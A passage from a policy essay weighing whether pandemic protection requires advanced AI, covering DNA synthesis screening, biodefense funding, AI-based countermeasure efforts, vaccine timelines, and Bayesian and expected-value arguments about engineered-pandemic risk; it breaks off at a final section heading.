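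The bill's supporters include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. In June 2026 they signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening, a non-AI protection, alongside Nobel laureates and leaders of American companies that make DNA (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The DNA makers also have a commercial reason to support it, because firms that screen carefully now bear a cost that less careful competitors avoid.

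European governments are moving in the same direction but have generally asked less of companies. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In January 2026, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that his organisation's cost-benefit analysis had found mandatory screening would be worth its cost to Britain even if no other country required it. At that time, the European Union's planned Biotech Act included mandatory screening as an option.

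Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies might screen their orders to keep selling to American customers, which would spread the practice without a treaty or other diplomacy. She worries about gridlock in Congress, companies that gain too much influence over their own regulators, and rules that fail to keep up with the technology.

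DNA screening may not remain reliable. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They are optimistic about improved methods, but accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped and say they would then prioritise other measures. Screening makes an attack harder and gives defenders more time, as Esvelt's word "delay" implies.

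Still, two administrations that disagreed on most things both made screening a condition of federal funding, and the second made the rules tougher. This counts against the claim that politics blocks every form of pandemic protection without AI. It is weaker evidence about expensive measures, because regulation needs little money from Congress and the affected companies wanted it.

### Who pays, and how few people work on it

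Private donors fund much of the work on worst-case pandemics. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme had given away hundreds of millions of dollars by August 2025, mostly for prevention, including DNA screening and safeguards on AI models. Governments have funded some relevant work, such as BARDA's research on masks and the CDC's sampling of travellers.

Snyder-Beattie estimated that fewer than 100 people were working full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. In November 2026 Monrad and colleagues could not find anyone working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, although they considered this necessary to reach their goals. When so few people work on a problem, a lack of results is weak evidence of what a serious effort could achieve.

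Donors could even buy some of the protection themselves. At $10 each, 30 million respirators would cost $300 million. Snyder-Beattie remarked that someone could spend $50 million on masks for Norway and have "no more pandemics in Norway". That exaggerates, since people would still have to wear the masks and the country would still need safe places to take them off. However much it spends, a foundation can't require employers to clean their air or laboratories to buy DNA from approved suppliers. A field that relies on a few donors can also lose its income suddenly, as Guarding Against Pandemics did when FTX collapsed.

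None of the three plans has been tested at scale. The claim that masks, vapour and improvised filters would together keep a country running rests on calculations and separate experiments, some of them 80 years old. Snyder-Beattie also says that getting out of a really bad pandemic would eventually require medical countermeasures. A defender of the necessity argument could therefore accept the whole plan and reply that only advanced AI would find the cure. The plan makes that reply less convincing, because a country whose power stations, water supply and laboratories still work can keep looking for a cure by ordinary means.

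Governments have bought physical protection on this scale before. According to *The four pillars*, Finland and Switzerland have invested so heavily in civil defense that all their citizens have access to bomb shelters, which are also built to withstand biological and chemical attack. These shelters cover only about 0.2% of the world's people, but two democracies paid for them in peacetime to prepare for a catastrophe that has not happened.

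## AI-based defense judged by the same test

Much of the appeal of AI-based defense is that it seems not to depend on a government deciding to pay for it. Since masks and treaties are judged by what governments have done with them, it would be unfair to judge AI by what it might one day do. AI-based defense already has a short history, so the same questions apply to it: how hard people have tried, what has helped or stopped them, and whether the obstacles would return.

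### The case for relying on AI

AI has advantages over the other routes. Investors pay for it whatever legislatures decide. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. Developers don't need a treaty, so Russia can't delay them as it has delayed the talks on biological weapons. AI already shortens parts of drug and vaccine design and is improving quickly.

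Legislatures are slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. If AI makes engineered pandemics feasible within a few years, a defense that develops just as fast looks attractive.

The most ambitious hope is that a very capable general AI system would do what institutions won't. It might invent a protection so cheap that anyone could make it, or run the factories and organise the deliveries itself. No such system exists, so nobody can check this against experience, but the smaller existing efforts are easier to judge.

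### Who is paying for it

The start-up Red Queen Bio wants biological defenses to grow as fast as AI's ability to help attackers. OpenAI led its first funding round of $15 million, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). Red Queen Bio plans to use leading AI models and automated laboratories to identify threats that AI could make possible and develop medical countermeasures in advance (TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity*). Its co-founder Hannu Rajaniemi calls the approach "defensive co-scaling", which means tying both the quality of defenses and their funding to the technology and capital behind AI, because government biodefense budgets can't grow exponentially. When he announced the company, it was still looking for a business model and borrowing ideas from catastrophe insurance.

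Valthos, another start-up backed by OpenAI, raised $30 million. It builds AI systems that quickly characterise biological sequences and update medicines to match, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*.

Together the two companies raised $45 million, which is about what the four technology giants spent every hour in 2025 and about 4% of BARDA's 2026 budget. Young companies often start small, so the sums matter less than who will buy the products. The obvious customers for a drug against a germ that may never appear are BARDA and the national stockpile, whose budgets the White House has twice tried to cut. Investors fund AI in general because people and companies pay to use it, but pandemic protection is still a public good when AI provides it.

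OpenAI's commitments fit this pattern. In September 2026 it promised $1 billion for cyberdefense, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Hospitals and power companies face cyberattacks every day and already pay for protection against them, but few pay for protection against a pandemic.

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for life sciences research. The next month, it began sponsoring access for vetted developers of biodefense tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several early partners, including a company that screens DNA orders by what the sequence would do, two American laboratories working on countermeasures, and CEPI, the international vaccine coalition, which wants to develop vaccines within 100 days. The announcement includes no dollar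 figure.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is larger. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are giving computing credits, model access and technical support rather than cash. Computing credits help researchers but can't be used to pay nurses or factory workers. The announcement gave no start date and didn't say over what period the government will spend its £100 million.

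The lab is good evidence that a government will pay for AI-based biodefense in an ordinary year. That helps the case for AI-based defense, but it also suggests that political support for biodefense is easier to win than pessimists believe. The lab is little evidence that anyone must build more powerful systems, since it can start work with existing models. Few people have yet tried to use AI for biodefense, so its modest results so far are no better evidence of what is possible than the missing respirator stockpiles are.

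### One vaccine, from sequence to arm

An AI system that could design a vaccine within a day of a virus's genetic sequence being published would have saved at most two days in designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. In January 2020, Moderna and American government scientists settled on a design two days after the sequence appeared. The American regulator authorised the vaccine 340 days later.

| Step | COVID-19 vaccines in the United States | What AI can shorten | What remains |
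|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 days (Moderna) | most of the work | someone has to share the sequence |
| First batch and early checks | 9 weeks (Moderna) | planning and analysis | laboratory work and materials |
| Trials in people | over 8 months (Moderna) | choosing candidates, finding volunteers | waiting for infections and side effects |
| Approval | under 3 weeks (Moderna) | preparing and reading documents | the regulator's decision |
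| Factories | expanded during the trials | improving the process | money before anyone knows the vaccine works |
| Purchase | contracts before approval | very little | BARDA, other agencies and donors |
| Delivery | over 5 months to give half the population a first dose | planning routes and supplies | health departments and their staff |
| Acceptance | about a fifth of people never had a dose | very little | public trust |

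The two days Moderna took to design its COVID-19 vaccine understate the importance of design, because scientists had already studied related coronaviruses for nearly 20 years. With a less familiar virus, they might not know which part to target, and AI could replace some of the years of research needed to find out. Scientists have looked for an HIV vaccine for four decades, so even a partial shortcut would be very valuable.

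Trials are harder to speed up. Moderna gave its vaccine to about 15,000 volunteers and a placebo to about 15,000 others, then waited for some volunteers to catch the disease. In the final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill and 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 11/185, or 94%. A better vaccine design does not make volunteers catch the virus sooner. Rare side effects also take many people to detect. If a vaccine harms one person in 10,000, researchers have to vaccinate about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

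A regulator could accept faster evidence, such as antibody levels in the blood, and AI might help show when that evidence is reliable. Britain's medicines regulator will work with the AI Biosecurity Lab on the rules for AI-designed medicines. A public agency would still make the decision, and it needs enough staff to do so quickly.

If cases double every five days, cutting two days from vaccine design would mean about a quarter fewer cases when the vaccine arrives. Cutting 60 days from trials would avoid 12 doublings, or a 4,096-fold increase. Real outbreaks slow long before that, but the comparison shows why the steps after design matter.

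OpenAI's 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, acknowledges that "Biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinical systems, public health work and trust. The company wants governments to fund testing, modernise how they buy products and support factories that can expand in an emergency. Much of this was already in the White House's 2021 pandemic plan, which Congress did not fund.

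The Ebola outbreak of 2026 is an early test of AI-based defense. OpenAI gave CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind in May, the month officials recognised the outbreak, and mentioned Ebola as one of the uses. By November, some candidate vaccines were still waiting to join a trial. This doesn't show that the model failed to help, because nobody knows how long the work would have taken without it. But the people of eastern Congo still had no approved vaccine half a year later, even though an advanced model had been available almost from the start.

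### Cheaper products and political will

Someone who favours the AI route can reasonably answer that political will comes in degrees, and that a better product needs less of it. An inhaled vaccine that keeps at room temperature would need fewer freezers and nurses. A vaccine that worked at a tenth of the usual dose would let existing factories supply the world far sooner. AI may help design both.

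AI might also reduce the number of expensive failures. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) notes that 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. If each candidate has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, a government has to back 22 of them to have a 90% chance of at least one success. If better design raised each candidate's chance to one in two, the government would need to back only four, which a legislature is much more likely to fund.

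But low cost has not been enough so far. Respirators for 40 million American workers would cost a few hundred million dollars at the price their advocates hope for, and the government has not bought them. A vaccine against the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola needed no new technology. A cheaper product helps most when a single foundation or small country can afford it, because then one willing buyer is enough. Ordinary engineering can also bring prices down that far, as the plan for a $10 respirator assumes.

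AI-based medicine also has public-good problems. Mahajan and Trefethen note that AI has recently found new results in parts of mathematics without new data, but they expect many of the remaining advances in medicine to need more observations as well as smarter models. No single institution has enough reason to pay for some of the most valuable datasets, so the OpenAI Foundation is giving more than $125 million to create and preserve such data. Philanthropy has also paid for much of the work on respirators and DNA screening.

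### Whether AI makes the danger worse first

In *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that speeding up AI development would do harm. Nobody today knows how to make a germ that could kill everyone, he argues, and even a malicious scientist at the forefront of the field would fail. AI that speeds up biology would bring that knowledge closer, even if every AI model refused to help with weapons, because general progress in biology also reveals the dangerous parts. If AI fits a century of progress into ten years, people might know how to make such a germ by 2036, leaving far less time to prepare.

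Dickens sees no way for a superintelligence to remove the danger except by controlling what everyone does with advanced biology, which amounts to controlling society. A short interval between the first dangerous AI and the all-powerful one would limit the biological risk, but would also leave little time to make the all-powerful one safe.

His starting point is open to dispute. One reader replied that some states have probably been able to build such a germ for decades but had no wish to end the world. On that view, AI matters mainly because it could extend the ability to small groups that do want to end it. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), who works on both bioengineering and how viruses jump between species, thinks AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but can't invent entirely new ones or remove the need for specialised supplies.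 Scientists have nonetheless already grown viruses that AI designed. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, believes there is still time to build layers of defense before AI-enabled weapons become a proven threat.

The best experiment on beginners found no clear benefit from AI. In a February 2026 study, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to attempt a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Some could use leading AI models from mid-2025, with certain safety filters switched off, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. According to Transformer, participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

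With groups of roughly equal size, those percentages amount to about four people against five. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate or making novices much less successful. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain that. The trial didn't cover models released since mid-2025. It also didn't cover trained biologists, and most of the experts Transformer spoke to worry more about them than about beginners. One of the models from that period outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, so skill on paper is evidently different from skill at the bench.

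That gap slows defenders as well as attackers. As the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), AI can help people gain knowledge faster, but physical laboratory work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. An attacker has to get that work right only once, while defenders have to make and deliver protection for millions of people.

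Dickens dismisses the balance between attack and defense as irrelevant because the ability to cause extinction will rise from zero to something. This seems mistaken, since the yearly risk is roughly the chance that somebody releases a germ that could cause extinction multiplied by the chance that defenses fail to contain it. If, to use invented numbers, AI made a release ten times as likely while respirators, clean air and early detection made failure one twentieth as likely, the risk would fall by half. Dickens's concern about timing still holds, because the chance of a release rises as knowledge spreads, while the chance of failure falls only if somebody buys and installs the equipment, which governments have mostly neglected to do.

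His claim about control is also too strong. Governments closely monitor enriched uranium without supervising every physicist, and screening DNA orders is a similarly limited control. Biology is harder to police because so many people use its tools for good reasons, so such measures would leave some risk, but pandemic protection can be adequate without eliminating it. Another reader suggested steering AI towards monitoring and defense, with limits on what the monitoring systems may do, and thought this could gain a lot of time.

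Control is a problem for the hope that AI will succeed where institutions fail. If a future system designs protections but leaves governments to test, buy and distribute them, government neglect remains an obstacle. A system that acts without waiting for governments would have to command laboratories, factories and perhaps police without anyone's consent, which is why many people fear advanced AI. A government could instead hand over limited powers, subject to courts and elections, but that would take more political will than buying respirators.

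Dickens concludes only that the wish to prevent an engineered pandemic is no reason to hurry AI development. Another objection is that the same reasoning would have counted against the internet, which has also made dangerous knowledge easier to find. That would be a good reply to a demand to ban AI on biological grounds alone, but Dickens's conclusion is narrower. It also holds up better than some of the steps he takes to reach it. In Binder's model, described earlier, delay is harmful because the danger from everything except AI stays constant while people wait. If AI progress itself raises the biological danger, slowing development removes part of that harm.

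### How far Amodei thinks defense can go

Amodei has long expected a great deal from AI in medicine, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He is much more cautious about outbreaks, where he expects defense to take years of operational work even in the best case. The two views are compatible because a cancer drug is still useful after a three-year trial, since cancer cases don't double from one week to the next as infections can in an outbreak.

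In the same essay he calls for developers to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing the risks can keep up, which he did not previously think necessary. He still opposes giving up on the technology, partly because that would leave it to authoritarian powers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how well they test them.

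Jetelina wonders whether AI companies' warnings are partly advertising for how powerful their products are. That suspicion is fair for claims about danger, but it applies less to Amodei's doubts about defense, since a company that sells AI would gain more from promising that its product will stop the next pandemic. If he thought only more powerful AI could provide protection, he would have to weigh the lives lost by slowing down against the time gained. His case for slowing down makes more sense if much of the protection has to come from other sources.

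### What narrow tools can already do

Kaelber doubts that slower progress in general models would prevent biological attacks in the way it might prevent cyberattacks, because chatbots are not the most important tools for designing biological products. Specialised models do much of that work, and they have improved greatly. In 2022 about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins would attach to its intended target. By 2025 about half did. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory once had to test about 3,000 designs and now has to test five, which a small team can manage. AlphaFold, another specialised model, has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, according to Transformer, about a thousand times as many as six decades of laboratory work had determined.

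If specialised models bring most of the benefit, the necessity argument is much weaker. But these models carry risks too, because most are freely available and a tool that designs treatments may also help to design toxins. The American non-profit NTI recommends restricting the riskier ones to verified users. The problem calls for rules on biological tools, and a more powerful general system would not remove it.

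Supporters of general AI have two good answers. The first is that specialised tools need expert users, and general systems could let many more defenders use them. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects scientists to send their questions to AI agents, which would run a set of narrow tools and explain the results. The second is that if attackers can use the best general models, defenders may need models at least as good. Rajaniemi doubts that anyone can build purely defensive technology first, as Vitalik Buterin has proposed, and thinks defenses have to draw on advances in general AI.

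The first answer is right that general systems are convenient, but a model does not have to be much more powerful than today's to operate other software. The second answer depends on the race between developers. As long as some of them keep releasing stronger models, defenders have reason to want the strongest available. This is a reason not to fall behind, but it can't show that the leading developers should speed up, because it would weaken if they slowed down together, as Amodei proposes.

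After the past year's progress, it would be rash to rule out that more powerful systems may find treatments nobody can foresee. At present, though, biosecurity specialists mostly ask for other measures. David Manheim told Transformer that the vast majority of measures against biological risk "have nothing to do with AI". Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, agree with Amodei that AI helps attackers faster than anyone can build physical defenses, but they call the problem highly tractable because the measures exist and the main shortage is of teams to carry them out. OpenAI's own action plan includes better respirators and cleaner air among the things that AI might help to develop and deploy, though people can already make both without AI.

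## What the cases show when taken together

AI-based defense depends on many of the same buyers, regulators and governments that have held back the other approaches. The table compares the cases by cost, how hard anyone pushed for them and what decided the outcome. Some costs are yearly and others are totals, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Case | Cost | How hard anyone pushed | What stopped it or let it succeed | Does AI-based defense meet the same obstacle? |
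|---|---|---|---|---|
| American countermeasure budgets | $33.5 billion more over three years | Agencies asked, but the White House sought cuts | Yearly budgets and a changing White House; Congress protected the base | Yes, the same agencies would buy its products |
| 2021 pandemic plan | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years | Three requests in 12 months, but no ultimatum | Other programmes in the bill had stronger defenders | Yes, for trials and factories |
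| Biological weapons inspections | Perhaps €40 million a year | Six years of talks, and more since 2022 | A few governments refused | Yes, for access to laboratories |
| BWC budget and staff | About $2 million a year | Very little | Late payments and little interest | Less so, since AI attracts money |
| Pandemic Fund | $1 billion a year | Appeals for voluntary pledges | Each donor could leave it to the others | Yes, in poor countries |
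| Pandemic Agreement annex | Little public money | Talks since July 2025, still going | Dispute over samples and vaccines | Yes, vaccine designers need the sequences |
| Smallpox eradication | $300 million over 13 years | Hardly at all until 1966, then hard | A strong office, with American and Soviet backing | It would need similar backing |
| PEPFAR | Over $130 billion since 2004 | Hard, by a president and then by Congress | One coordinator and visible patients | It could also lose a president's support |
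| Operation Warp Speed | At least $20 billion | Very hard, in an emergency | One office that ordered vaccines in advance | It would need the same advance orders |
| Respirators for 40 million workers | $2 billion at today's price | A few people, mostly with donors' money | Nobody placed a large order | Yes, unless one donor can afford the product |
| DNA screening | Little public money | Two administrations and the DNA makers | A condition on research grants; no law yet for private buyers | Rules for AI models also need political support |

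Cost explains little about which measures governments adopted. The United States has spent more than $130 billion on PEPFAR, its global HIV program, but has not spent $2 billion on respirators. The effort people put into campaigning for a measure explains more, because the only sustained campaign that clearly failed was the one for biological weapons inspections, which needed nearly every government to agree.

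### Money, consensus and attention

Underinvestment does not explain every failure, because some of these attempts would have failed with any budget. A shortage of money was the obstacle for the 2021 plan and for the Pandemic Fund.

A larger budget would not have persuaded Russia to admit inspectors, and it would not settle who owns the genetic sequence of a new virus. In both cases, governments failed to agree. A smaller group of governments can sometimes go ahead without the rest, but the country that most needs inspecting may stay out.

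Where hardly anyone asked for funding, the problem was a lack of attention. Only a few people have worked on a respirator stockpile, and the Biological Weapons Convention nearly lost its staff in 2017 because members paid late. COVID-19 changed this less than one might expect. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors, describes policymakers and traditional charitable funders as tired of the subject, and quotes Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on "COVID fatigue" in government. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord observed that people unite against a common threat for only a few months before old divisions return. He thought the pandemic had not produced even the panic phase of the cycle of panic and neglect, since spending to prepare for future pandemics stayed weak in Britain and was weaker still in the United States.

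That is slightly too harsh on the United States, where biodefense spending grew from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. These figures come from 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, whose count must be wider than the official one. After inflation, spending rose by about a fifth, which is a small response to a pandemic that cost the country trillions of dollars.

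AI-based defense has its clearest advantage where biodefense is underfunded because it gets too little attention. Investors and ministers are interested in AI, and Britain's new biosecurity lab would probably have had more trouble getting £100 million for ventilation. But lack of attention is also the easiest cause of underinvestment to fix without AI, so it gives little reason to accept a large risk from AI.

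### Two readings of low spending

Pessimists take decades of low spending on biodefense as proof that pandemic protection can't be achieved without AI. Effective altruists, who try to find where money and effort do the most good, usually see it as a sign that the field is neglected and that more investment would therefore bring high returns.

The second reading rests on a formula in which the good an extra dollar does equals a problem's importance times its solvability times its neglectedness. Solvability is how much of the problem disappears when resources grow by a given percentage, and neglectedness is one divided by the resources already committed. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the world spends about $130 billion a year on disease outbreaks, and an earlier estimate by Gregory Lewis, one of its contributors, that only about $1 billion a year effectively goes towards the very worst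 biological catastrophes. If the two problems were equally important and equally solvable, an extra dollar would do 130 times as much good when spent on the worst catastrophes. A pessimist therefore has to argue that work on these catastrophes is very much harder, and say by how much.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* points out that neglectedness predicts impact best when other funders choose at random. If they instead shared one's values and chose well, they would already have moved their money to wherever it did the most good, and the causes left with nothing would be the bad ones. Real funders are somewhere in between, so low spending may reflect something they know about a problem. The essay suggests looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the money would do.

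Pandemic protection fits that description fairly well, because governments underfund it for political reasons, such as the inability of future pandemic victims to lobby. None of these reasons is evidence that respirators don't work.

A pessimist can answer that the next request will fail for the same reasons. This objection holds for someone who wants to lobby Congress, because political obstacles make the problem harder for them to solve. It matters much less to a donor who could buy 30 million respirators directly. So the same low spending can suggest high returns for a foundation and poor returns for a lobbyist.

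Lobbying also has a threshold. A campaign that wins over 40 of 100 senators may achieve nothing until it wins the remaining votes needed for a majority. A little extra effort may therefore fail even on a badly neglected problem, while a much larger effort succeeds. Optimists about neglected causes sometimes miss this, but it also means that a series of small failed campaigns is weak evidence about whether a big one would succeed.

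### How much one failure proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, shows what decides between the two readings. Here, the political route is "closed" if no realistic effort would win adequate protection, and "open" if a serious effort could. The numbers that follow are invented.

Start at even odds, and suppose that an attempt on a closed route fails 95% of the time. If hardly anyone pushed, the attempt might well have failed on an open route too, say 60% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the route is closed is

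0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%.

If people pushed hard, failure on an open route would be more surprising. Put it at 20%, and the same failure raises the probability to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%.

Both cases have the same outcome and differ only in how likely it was on an open route, so the effort behind each case matters more than the size of the shortfall. The 2021 plan falls in the middle, since the White House asked repeatedly but never insisted. If such a campaign would fail 40% of the time on an open route, its failure raises the probability that the route is closed to 70%. The inspection talks come closest to the 83% case, but they are evidence about inspections, which a country doesn't need in order to buy masks.

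Weak evidence also leaves old disagreements almost where they were, so both sides can look at the same budgets and feel confirmed. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that pandemic protection without AI was unachievable moves to 28% after a half-hearted attempt fails, and someone who started at 80% moves to 86%.

Successes can move the estimate much further. On these numbers, a hard push succeeds 5% of the time on a closed route and 80% of the time on an open one, so a single success would lower the estimated probability that the route is closed from 83% to 23%. The success would have to be at the same task, though, and success against smallpox is weaker evidence about preparing for an unknown germ. A determined campaign for a national respirator stockpile would be a much better test, and its failure would be better evidence for the pessimist than anything in the American record so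 far.

### Failures with a common cause

If the failures were independent evidence, each failure of a half-hearted attempt would multiply the odds that pandemic protection without AI is unachievable by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Five such failures would raise even odds to roughly ten to one, a probability of 91%, and ten would raise the probability to 99%.

That calculation is valid only if the failures were independent, and many were not. The proposed cuts to BARDA, the damage to PEPFAR, the loss of American money for the Pandemic Fund and the emptying of the White House pandemic office all came from one administration. The successive cuts to the 2021 plan were stages of a single negotiation. Counting each of these events as a separate failure overstates the evidence.

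Suppose the route is open, but there is a 60% chance that the people in power take no interest in pandemics. In that case all five attempts fail; otherwise at least one succeeds. The chance of five failures is then 60%, the same as the chance of one failure was before, so the probability that the route is closed stays at about 61%.

The common cause of these failures may be permanent, as a pessimist could fairly reply, because future victims will never have a vote, whichever administration is in power. If that alone were enough to prevent funding, pandemic protection without AI really would be unachievable. But some governments have overcome this lasting obstacle. The United States pays for missile defense, although the future victims of a nuclear attack can't vote as victims either, and Finland and Switzerland paid for shelters.

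Smallpox, HIV and COVID-19 were all killing people when governments paid to fight them, so these successes should not count as three independent proofs that governments will pay for prevention.

### What this means for the risks of AI

Even if the political route were closed, the case for powerful AI might not become much stronger. Let *B* be the biological risk, *g* the share of it that AI would remove, *f* the share that non-AI protection would remove if the world achieved it, and *q* the chance of achieving it. The reduction in biological risk from AI is then

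*g* × *B* × (1 − *q* × *f*).

The term in brackets is the part of the risk expected to remain after non-AI protection. This example uses *B* = 3%, *g* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.5. The value of *f* roughly matches the minimum effect Andrew Snyder-Beattie's team expects from its plan, which Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours described as cutting the worst biological risks by at least half.

AI lowers the risk by 2.4 percentage points if non-AI protection has no chance (*q* = 0) and by 1.32 points if it is very likely (*q* = 0.9). Whether protection without AI is achievable therefore changes the benefit of AI by about one percentage point.

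The benefit of powerful AI must be weighed against the catastrophic risk it adds. The funding record changes the answer only when that added risk is between 1.32 and 2.4 points. At 5 points, the biological argument for AI fails even if the non-AI route is completely closed, and at half a point it succeeds even if that route is wide open. The range widens as *f*, the share of the danger that non-AI protection could remove, increases. If *f* were 90%, the benefit of AI at *q* = 0.9 would fall to 0.46 points, and it would matter much more whether governments could be persuaded.

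The calculation tests only the biological argument. It leaves out AI's other benefits, such as cures for ordinary diseases, so it can't settle whether to build powerful AI. It also assumes that AI removes the same share of the danger whether or not people have masks and clean air. AI's benefit would be smaller if it mainly stopped attacks that these measures would have stopped anyway, and larger if it mainly stopped the others.

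A more serious omission is that AI may first increase *B*. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

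If AI multiplies the danger by five and then removes 80% of it, the danger returns to its original level (5 × 0.2 = 1), and the calculation shows no benefit. The fivefold figure probably overstates the harm from building more powerful systems, because part of the increase comes from models that already exist. The trial in which AI gave novices no clear help in a real laboratory also gives reason to doubt that AI's results on a written test imply such a large increase in risk. But anyone who sets *g* at 0.8 should also say how *B* changes in the meantime.

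The experts expected ordinary safeguards to remove about two thirds of the risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, they put it at 0.4% if companies protected their models against tricks that get around refusals and the law required DNA sellers to screen orders and customers. Neither measure requires a more powerful model.

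### Ord's estimates and Thorstad's criticism

The 3% in the sum is close to Ord's well-known estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. An existential catastrophe means extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, for example through an unrecoverable collapse. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 and from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, so nearly all the pandemic risk in his estimate comes from engineering.

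On these figures, the biological argument for powerful AI fails by a wide margin. AI would remove at most 3.3 percentage points of risk from engineered pandemics while posing a risk of 10 points. The comparison is rough, because the 10 points cover all AI risk over the century, and a single decision to speed up or slow down would change only part of that. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports Ord's warning not to take the figures as precise, since "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude". Errors of a factor of three in opposite directions would be enough to swap the two numbers. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that none of the figures had moved far and that the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed.

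The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, found no argument in Ord's chapter that supports the figure of 1 in 30. Ord describes laboratory leaks, but Thorstad notes that a thousand-page study commissioned by the American government modelled no accident with more than 80 million deaths and never mentioned existential risk. Ord describes the size of the Soviet weapons programme but leaves out how far it fell short. Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Ord argues that cheaper biotechnology will eventually reach people who want to kill everyone, and gives the cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted this, and says that even if it did, that would not show that anyone will have the means to do it.

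Some of these points are stronger than others. A germ can be a poor battlefield weapon because it is slow and can't be controlled, but those qualities would not prevent a pandemic. One reader also objected that amateur biology in 2023 is weak evidence about 2085, when the tools will be better. That objection is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing argument for the 1 in 30 estimate. Thorstad shows that the estimate has weak support, but not that the true risk is low.

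He also says that most experts are deeply sceptical of estimates like Ord's. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* examines the surveys and finds them too poor to show whether this is true. In one of them, a 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts included 12 graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology. Their final forecasts were a 0.8% chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction from an engineered germ. These forecasts are inconsistent, because extinction would also count as a catastrophe.

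The full tournament had 169 participants, about half of whom had strong forecasting records. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they considered extinction from biological causes less likely than extinction from AI or nuclear war. 80,000 Hours gives group medians for biological extinction from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, with the forecasters generally lower than the experts. These estimates don't all measure the same thing or cover the same period, but putting them into the formula gives an idea of the range.

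| Estimate of *B* | AI's benefit if *q* = 0 | AI's benefit if *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 (Ord) | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 1 in 100 (highest tournament median) | 0.8 points | 0.44 points |
| 1 in 50,000 (lowest tournament median) | 0.0016 points | 0.0009 points |

The result changes by a factor of more than 1,000 down a column, but by a factor of less than two across a row. With these values of *g* and *f*, disagreement about how dangerous engineered pandemics are affects the result far more than disagreement about whether governments will pay for protection.

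If Thorstad is right, that weakens the necessity argument more than the case for ordinary protection. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3% within our lifetimes, but also cites an even chance of another pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. The prospect of another COVID-19 would be reason enough to pay for masks and clean air, but it is a much weaker justification for risking extinction from AI.

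### Which route could be ready first

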